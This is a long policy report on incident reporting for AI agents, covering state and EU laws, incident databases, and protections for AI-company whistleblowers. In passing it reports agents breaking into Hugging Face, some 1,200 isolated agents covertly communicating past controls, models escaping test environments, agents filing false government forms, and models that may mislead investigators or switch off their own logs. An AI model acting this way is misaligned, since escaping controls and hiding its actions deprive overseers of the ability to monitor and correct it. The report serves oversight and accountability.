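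A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The event must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That fits the definition. Losing control of hundreds of agents isn't enough unless somebody is hurt, and there were no reports of injuries. The break-in was a cyberattack, but nothing suggests that it did anywhere near $1 billion of damage.

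The deception category comes closest to applying. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The communication arguably bypassed OpenAI's controls. But it would also have to involve deceiving OpenAI and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge from the outside and hard for a developer to judge within 15 days. METR's report appeared the month after the break-in.

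SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same state office. In principle, an engineer at Hugging Face could have filed a report on the day of the break-in. However, the engineer would have had to meet the same high threshold for a critical safety incident as OpenAI, with far less information. SENSOR avoided this problem by giving doctors a looser reporting guideline.

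State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks the threshold is a mistake. Pho reports that he would have preferred an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have been more likely to qualify, though the developer would still have had to judge the risk. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed.

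In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November, California sued the company over the break-in, which the state had not required it to report. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

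### New York, the European Union and Australia

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York agreed to bring the law's wording closer to California's before it took effect, so the two laws will probably differ mainly in how quickly developers must report, rather than in which events they must report. Ziosi also lists Illinois among the states that have followed California's approach.

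The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It covers events that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm.

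According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, which California's rules did not require it to report. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an outside investigation afterwards, nor do they require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. An employer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities. This is closer to a workplace reporting system than anything in the American laws, though the duty falls on the employer, not on the worker who noticed the problem. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

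Australia announced its own plans on November 10, two months after learning of the Medicare breach. According to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, companies that develop or operate frontier models in the country would have to report incidents rapidly, accept independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development and deployment. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

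All the deadlines in force or adopted are counted from when a developer discovers or confirms an incident. If the Medicare breach had counted under California's law, OpenAI's 15 days would have run out by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it contacted Services Australia. But OpenAI would have missed no deadline in the 54 days before that. A developer that rarely checks its records could meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

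These reports also go to a government office, not to the people affected. Even if California had received a timely report about the Medicare breach, Services Australia would still have had to find out some other way. The US federal guidance includes telling affected parties among its ten practices, but following it is voluntary.

### Which incidents each rule would catch

Apart from California's answer on Hugging Face, the entries below are readings of the definitions, not official decisions.

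| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare website | Police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal "control incident" (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Australia (proposed) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

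The two entries marked "probably" under the federal definition depend on how significant a false form is. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like a control incident, because the model was told to work in a practice environment but entered a live government process. The police tip is a little less clear, because the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on real web pages. But Anthropic counts it as a form that Claude should not have submitted.

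The main difficulty in applying the EU rules is deciding whether a breach is "serious". The agent on the Medicare site read files it should not have seen but apparently took no personal information. The police tip and the visa applications caused too little harm to fit easily into any of the four categories.

California's law might not apply to the police tip even if the tip had caused serious harm, because Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

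The only definition that probably covers all four incidents is the one that nobody has to follow.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the current rules do not reliably ensure that anybody reports such incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety elsewhere. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
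3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and make sure the industry shares the lessons.

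The second recommendation matters most for the four incidents in the table, since all of them came from developers' own work. The fourth recommendation would help people who receive agents' submissions. If the message in Philadelphia's spam folder had carried a reliable label, a clerk could have seen that it came from an Anthropic model and told the company in July.

The case for keeping data is also strong. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and Anthropic found its January breach in transcripts that were about seven months old. Both breaches might have stayed unknown without these records, and occupational investigators rarely have records as good.

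Events in July support sharing lessons. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to run a search, which found four breaches that Anthropic had not known about, at least one of them six months old. A sentinel event is supposed to prompt this kind of search. The search depended on OpenAI going public and Anthropic choosing to act, and neither company was following a rule that required it to do so.

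GovAI's seven recommendations mostly cover what developers should report, keep and fix. None would by itself give an office worker, a website operator or a police clerk a way to report an incident. The recommendations would improve what developers disclose about the incidents they find but do less about the incidents they miss.

### The case for a high threshold

One good reason to require reports only about very serious events is the number of minor ones. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one serious incident for every 2.3 million flags. These figures show how quickly a vague definition of a reportable incident could overwhelm a small office with reports, though nobody proposes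 sending every flag to a regulator.

Candid reports also carry legal risks. Hoefer observes that a good report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing the company. If every minor event required such a report, lawyers might start to shape what engineers write down. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes this a practical concern, although the state could have sued without any mandatory report.

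Reports can also create security risks. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations in its October cases, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A government database of thousands of detailed reports would be a valuable target for hackers.

Finally, Ziosi describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A narrow rule is easier to apply consistently, and a legislature can widen it once officials know what they need.

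These arguments are stronger against requiring a full report on every event than against collecting any information about minor ones. A developer could send a few lines about a false police tip, or a monthly count of similar cases, without writing an account of who knew what. GovAI's proposal already reserves independent investigations for sufficiently serious events. SENSOR-Pesticides similarly handles its many mild cases by rating severity separately.

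A high threshold also works against SB 53's aim of gathering evidence. Under the enacted definition, agents could break into several organisations in a year without anyone having to file a report. If a more harmful incident then occurred, the state would have nothing to compare it with and no record of whether smaller incidents had been getting more common.

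## The AI Incident Database and what it shows about workplaces

Many AI incidents become public, usually through news coverage, even though no law requires anyone to report them. The AI Incident Database, a public website launched in 2020, collects these cases, and researchers often use it to study how AI fails. Some of its cases come from workplaces, but the way it gathers them limits what researchers can learn from them.

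### How a case gets into the database

The AI Incident Database asks people to submit an event even when they doubt that it qualifies, much as SENSOR asked doctors to report on suspicion. Editors then decide what to accept, using rules that expand as unfamiliar cases arrive. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) briefly defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", so a warning about possible future harm doesn't qualify.

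The definition is broad, but the evidence requirement is stricter. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), every incident needs at least one third-party report. Most of these reports are news articles. If a nurse notices that a summarising tool leaves out patients' allergies, the database can't include the case until somebody publishes an account of it. SENSOR-Pesticides, by contrast, can accept a farm worker's word and classify the case as "possible".

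The contents therefore depend heavily on what journalists find interesting. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that databases built from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few harms that are chronic or spread thinly over many people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, adds that large, English-speaking organisations are over-represented.

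*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users didn't give them, points out that nonfatal technical incidents rarely make the news. Even those that do can take months to reach a database. If an agent deleted a colleague's spreadsheet and hid the deletion, the incident would probably never appear in one.

Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing biases. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident gets less attention as AI becomes ordinary. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, but does not measure the difference.

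The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated alternative. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily search through a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out "incidents", in which AI led to harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could have. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, because later ones are likely to show up as a separate event.

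The monitor is faster than a team of editors and covers much more news, but it does not yet accept reports from workers or anyone else. The OECD is developing an open submission process. Until that opens, both collections will mostly miss failures that no journalist hears about.

### Finding the incidents that happened at work

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for workplace cases. They started with 1,256 incidents from 2013 to 2025 and the 6,163 news items about them, and used a GPT-5 model from OpenAI for most of the sorting.

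The model first classified each incident by whether a worker or organisation was using AI to assist with, automate or manage a job task. It excluded incidents that affected only customers or the public, and those in which someone used AI to commit a crime. This left 286 incidents, or about 23%.

That is about 22 a year worldwide. SENSOR-Pesticides recorded more than 500 cases a year in 12 US states. Pesticides may well injure more workers than AI does, but much of the gap probably exists because nobody is paid to look for AI cases and follow them up.

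The researchers next used O*NET, a US database of occupations that lists 18,796 tasks, to work out what job the AI had been doing. They kept common computer-based tasks that AI was likely to affect, then narrowed these to the ones that several of the workers they surveyed knew well. This left 171 tasks in 12 sectors, including law, healthcare, education and human resources.

The model compared each incident with the tasks in its sector and kept a match only if the AI's work on that task was the main source of the incident. It found at least one match for 214 of the 286 incidents. The later results exclude the other 72, so they don't cover every workplace case in the database. Seventy-eight tasks matched no incident. AI may do those tasks well, or its failures at them may not be newsworthy.

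### What "misaligned" means in this study

The researchers surveyed 202 workers who knew the tasks well and 197 US developers with AI expertise. For each task, respondents rated 12 pairs of opposite traits on a five-point scale. For one pair, they rated whether an AI system should be imaginative and bring new ideas, or stay practical and follow familiar approaches.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call a system "misaligned" if it did a task with traits that differed from those workers would have preferred. The model read news reports of each incident and judged whether the AI had shown an unwanted trait, such as being too imaginative, and whether the incident would have happened without it. They counted an incident as caused by misalignment if the AI had shown the trait, the incident would not have happened otherwise, and the surveyed workers had preferred the opposite trait.

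The study's definition of misalignment is much broader than an agent acting against its instructions. In one incident, Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers automated decisions to fire people, based mainly on punctuality, and drivers lost their work over delays caused by traffic and weather. The human resources workers in the survey wanted a system that could explain its decisions and was open to challenge, so the study counts Amazon's system as misaligned, even though it did roughly what its developers had built it to do.

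### What the study found

By this definition, misalignment caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84% (the paper also gives 83%). The share was highest in law, at 97%, and lowest in data analysis, at 81%.

In 59% of the misaligned tasks, workers wanted a precise system and got a "basic" one. In 27%, the system was too simple when workers needed insight, and in 24%, it treated everyone alike when workers needed it to adapt to individuals. One system could fail in several of these ways at once.

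The type of failure varied by sector. Legal incidents often involved "imaginative" systems that made up court cases. A South African legal team discovered that its research tool, supposedly trained on South African precedents, had invented case law for an urgent filing. Incidents involving imaginative systems became more common after 2022, when generative AI spread, while those involving systems that were too fast to explain their outputs declined.

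The figure of 84% is less striking because the survey's definitions made a high share likely. The survey defined "basic" as fast and simple even if less perfect, and its opposite as highly skilled and precise. Almost any serious mistake by an AI system can be described as a lack of precision, and few workers would ask for less precision.

The study also has no comparison group. If 84% of the tasks that go well also involve a system with some unwanted trait, misalignment in this sense does not help predict which tasks will go wrong. To find out, researchers would need to examine ordinary uses of AI as well as incidents.

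De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the misaligned tasks to developers, although their counts (293 out of 378) give 78%. The attribution is weak either way because it rests on the stated preferences of surveyed developers, who didn't necessarily build the systems in the incidents. The surveyed workers weren't the ones involved in the incidents either. The result is better evidence that developers and workers want different things than that a particular developer caused a particular incident.

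### How well the automated sorting worked

The researchers checked each step on 100 incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If the model agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other, they revised its instructions and tried again.

| Question | Two researchers | Model, first try | Model, after revision |
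|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen at work? | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Which tasks was the AI doing? | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Which unwanted traits did it show? | 0.87 | 0.90 | Not needed |

These scores are high, but the revised instructions were tested on the same 100 incidents that had exposed the errors, which likely raised the scores. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test. Agreement on the other incidents is probably somewhere between the two scores.

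For the second and third questions, the researchers also saw the model's answers before judging them, which may have inclined them to agree. The model and the researchers relied on the same news stories, so if a journalist misunderstood why a system failed, both could arrive at the same wrong answer.

The method would still be useful to a surveillance centre. A model could sort thousands of workers' reports by task and sector, and people could check a sample. The centre would need to check a new sample whenever it changed the model's instructions.

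### Why counts can't measure risk

Even perfect sorting wouldn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident count depends on how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

Counting entries is also a problem because each can cover a very different number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Some entries were about one person, while others summarised warnings about many.

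Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments do what health agencies do in an epidemic, and use imperfect data to judge roughly what stage a problem has reached. They propose six phases:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion, unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
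4. **Endemic, unmitigated.** The rate settles at a high level and the harm becomes routine.
5. **Endemic, mitigated.** Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare, mitigated.** Controls work well and incidents are few and mild.

Each phase suggests a different response. A government might only monitor in the second phase but send investigators in the third. But most phases depend on a rate, so a centre still needs a rough estimate of how much people use the system.

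### Self-driving cars: a case with a denominator

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the AI Incident Database with official records.

The two barely matched. The database held at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase using each source separately, the sources agreed on 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, which gives:

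Kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.06

The database could even show risk rising when it was falling. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk recorded in the database rose after the suspension because the story attracted so much coverage.

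The mileage makes it possible to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California:

39 ÷ 23.4 = 1.67 incidents per million miles

The figure of 39 is hard to interpret on its own, but the rate can be compared with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers and tracked over time. Over these four years, the number of incidents stayed about level while the rate per mile fell slightly, though the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

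The comparison with human drivers is rough because the incident count and the mileage don't cover exactly the same driving. The 39 incidents include near misses and software faults that a human driver would never report to the police, and some happened outside California. The mileage is also incomplete. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the annual reports needn't include driving under deployment permits, which cover commercial services.

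This matters more as companies move from testing to carrying passengers. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that test mileage fell from over 9 million to about 4.5 million in a year. If companies had driven another 23.4 million miles commercially over the four years, the true rate would be half of 1.67. The department has proposed rules that would add commercial miles.

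Abraham and colleagues also read the database's reports using their own expert judgment, without the official figures. They correctly identified when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. They conclude that a panel of experts could judge phases where no official data exist. That is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history, and they acknowledge that they had found changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in the cars' safety.

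### Deepfakes: a case without one

Nobody counts how many deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people) are made, so Abraham and colleagues needed a substitute for the number of uses to set against their 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They used the "stars" that programmers give to projects they like on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, gave older stars less weight, and adjusted for how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google.

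The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. The researchers call this phase "endemic, unmitigated". Under their six-phase rules it would be "endemic, mitigated", but they rejected that label because they had no evidence that any outside measure had reduced the risk. A government relying on the label might decide differently depending on which of the two it saw.

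In the last eight months, incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest in the data. The adjusted risk still fell almost to its long-term average, because it substitutes stars for actual use and the tools had gained so many of them. Deepfakes may have become less harmful per use, but Abraham and colleagues leave that question open. A star means only that a programmer liked a project, and one person with one tool can make thousands of fakes.

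The two cases also differ in who can respond. Uber stopped testing within days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody can withdraw a deepfake tool that thousands of people have already copied.

### What could serve as a denominator for agents at work?

Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing the question out in full before looking for data, in the form "Among [these people or systems] that [do this], how many [harms] per [period]?" An office might ask, "Among tasks in which an agent can edit a company's files, in how many per month does the agent delete something nobody asked it to delete?" The denominator is the number of tasks in which an agent can edit the files. THOR's researchers could look up the size of the UK workforce, but public data on AI use rarely exist.

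The UK government's AI Security Institute has produced one partial substitute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools that programmers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Each tool is a small program that lets an agent do something, such as send an email or edit a file. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

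Software development tools made up 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads. The share of use going to "action" tools, which change something rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, *How are AI Agents used?*, adds that half of downloads were general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser. The number of packages that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

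These figures can help a reporting centre decide where to look. A centre with few staff might recruit its first sentinel reporters from software developers, who seem to use agents most, and then from finance, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

Download counts are less useful for calculating rates. Total downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million, a 175-fold increase. If reports of agent incidents had risen tenfold over the same period, reports per download would have fallen by 94%. That might only mean that people were downloading tools without using them, even though it would look like a great improvement in safety.

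Stein could see downloads of a tool but not whether an agent ever used it. The download figures cover only about a quarter of the published tools, and they leave out tools that companies build into their own products, such as a calendar tool that comes with an office worker's chatbot.

The companies that run the models have much better numbers. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security breaches and found four, or about one in 120 million. Outsiders can calculate that rate only because Anthropic published both figures, and it applies mainly to tests and training, so it is weak evidence about offices. For offices, a surveillance centre could ask a sample of employers how many tasks they give to agents, without seeing the tasks themselves.

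### Open models, where no single developer sees all use

Developers can't supply the numbers for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In October 2026 the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University published a memo on this problem, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, in response to New York's new AI law. In it, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should cover the whole "deployment supply chain", because the developer of an open model often can't observe what goes wrong.

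Suppose a dental practice uses a booking agent from a small software firm, which built it on an open model and rents computers from a cloud company. One morning the agent cancels 40 appointments. The receptionist sees the empty waiting room, and the software firm may have a log. The cloud company sees only that a computer is busy, and the model's developer sees nothing. If only the developer has a duty to report, the incident will go unreported.

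New York's law defines the models it covers by the computing power and money needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds can't account for agents, and that a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting where people use it are better guides to risk. As an example of what smaller systems can do, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

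A rule based on setting and tools would be harder to apply. A regulator can estimate the computing power behind a few large models but can't easily track every business that gives an agent access to its bookings. Engineered stone posed the same problem, with more than 1,300 small shops in California alone. Reports from workers could help because the regulator wouldn't need to know about the dental practice until something went wrong there.

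Matias and Zhang also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. A receptionist who asks the agent why it cancelled the appointments may get a false answer. A centre should therefore record the agent's explanation as a claim and look for logs to check it against.

Matias and Zhang's memo also recommends common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, systems that make reporting cheaper, and strong rules on documenting and limiting conflicts of interest, because New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The software firm in the example has such a conflict because it has the best evidence of what happened but could lose customers by reporting it. The receptionist has less to lose from blaming the agent, unless the practice's owner chose it.

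## Confidential reports from inside AI companies

Employees of an AI company can see how it tests its agents, while a receptionist can only describe what an agent did to her bookings. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, warning that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

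### What insiders can see

Researchers can watch a model change during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety teams read that reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by former OpenAI employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions an investigation into why the reasoning of one family of models had become harder to monitor. A customer who sees only finished answers would be unlikely to notice this change.

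Evaluators read transcripts of tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Safety staff also know which tests were monitored and which warnings the company has received. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments.

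Some of these people aren't employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Data labellers, who rate or correct a model's answers to produce training data, see less of a model's development. They may notice that their instructions reward confident guessing, for example, but they often won't know which product their ratings will affect.

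Better software could replace some of these human reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face breach with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A replay of a known attack doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise on an ordinary day. The two employees also gave their warning months ahead, and it was about the monitoring itself, which can't flag a test that nobody has connected it to.

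### Whistleblowing and incident reporting

A whistleblower alleges that somebody is breaking the law or putting people in danger. A routine incident report doesn't have to accuse anyone.

Reporting an incident is different from whistleblowing. For example, an evaluator might find that an agent switched off its own log during a test. She reports an incident when she writes this up so that her team and other developers can check for the same problem. It would be whistleblowing if her manager told her to delete the transcript and she went to the state attorney general.

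Accusing an employer is risky, so most people will do it rarely and only after other approaches have failed. A surveillance centre needs to hear about the switched-off log much earlier, when nobody has done anything wrong. But AI workers are protected mostly by whistleblower laws, which generally cover only reports of something more serious than a strange event.

### California's protections

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents, also protects their employees from retaliation. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, such as a developer failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risks or ignoring its own published safety framework.

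A smaller group, called "covered employees", can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law. They are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the group probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but the wording is unclear and courts may have to decide who is covered.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies here too. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that such a danger exists, not proof.

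Under the text published by FindLaw, covered employees can make protected reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety organisations. A developer also can't use a contract to stop covered employees from making these reports.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the reporting employee every month and give their officers and directors a summary every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). If the two OpenAI employees' warning had qualified and gone through such a channel, the directors should have heard about it within a few months.

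LawAI found that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel but needs "reasonable cause" for protection from retaliation. Someone who reports a hunch in good faith could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the law shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. It is also unclear what a report about danger would achieve, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

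Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell how often employees have used these protections. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. It requires the attorney general to publish anonymised summaries of these reports, but only from January 2027.

### Europe, and a stalled federal bill

The European Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, launched a reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions and check on progress without giving their names. Investigators can therefore ask the sender what happened next, which is often impossible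 with anonymous reports.

Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that when the tool launched, people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach were not yet protected from retaliation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to cover them from August 2, 2026. The directive also protects family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where, according to LawAI, both members of a couple often work in AI.

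The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would forbid employers to punish people for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would protect people who deploy AI as well as those who develop it, and that 22 groups back it. But LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced.

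The table compares who can use the California and EU arrangements. The entries are readings of the rules, not official decisions.

| Who wants to report | California | EU tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at a developer | Protected for legal violations and catastrophic risks | Can report |
| Other employee of a developer | Protected for legal violations | Can report |
| Contractor at a developer | Usually not protected | Can report |
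| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Probably can report |
| Worker at a company that only uses AI | Protected for legal violations | Only if the AI Office supervises the system |

California excludes contractors, which probably leaves out most data labellers, who often work for separate firms and may live abroad. A court might still treat a contractor who works full-time for one developer as an employee.

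Workers at companies that use AI but don't develop it are the largest group with little protection. If an AI booking agent cancels 40 appointments, the receptionist has seen a failure but probably not a crime. In Europe she might be able to complain through the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires complainants to identify themselves.

### Firings and non-disclosure terms

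AI workers have complained about these risks for years. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees and others asked AI companies in an open letter to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). The next month, whistleblowers said they had complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure terms were illegally restrictive (Portland Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

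In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it, alleging that it had fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, the concerns he raised included discriminatory bias. Сизов (2026) reports in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* that Kim left in September 2025. That was more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he probably can't rely on its new protections.

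The most prominent dispute began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote the October letter. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the breach. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was fired over access to an executive's email, access she had asked the IT department to remove.

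OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," one of its research leaders wrote in a memo. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific in public. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge who is right.

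Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the firings could discourage other employees from reporting problems. Korbak and colleagues write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this and the three have an obvious interest in saying so. They also say that OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and they ask the company to state clearly how staff may work with safety organisations. With clearer rules, OpenAI could enforce them more fairly and employees would know what they could share.

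SB 53 might not have helped the three. METR isn't one of the law's permitted recipients, and Korbak talked to METR as part of his job rather than to expose a violation. The law protects formal disclosures to a government office better than the everyday conversations that bring many problems to light.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the firings on October 29. They also complained, Constantin reports, that the company's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. This supports the argument in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The exceptions depend on leaks, such as the emails The New York Times obtained.

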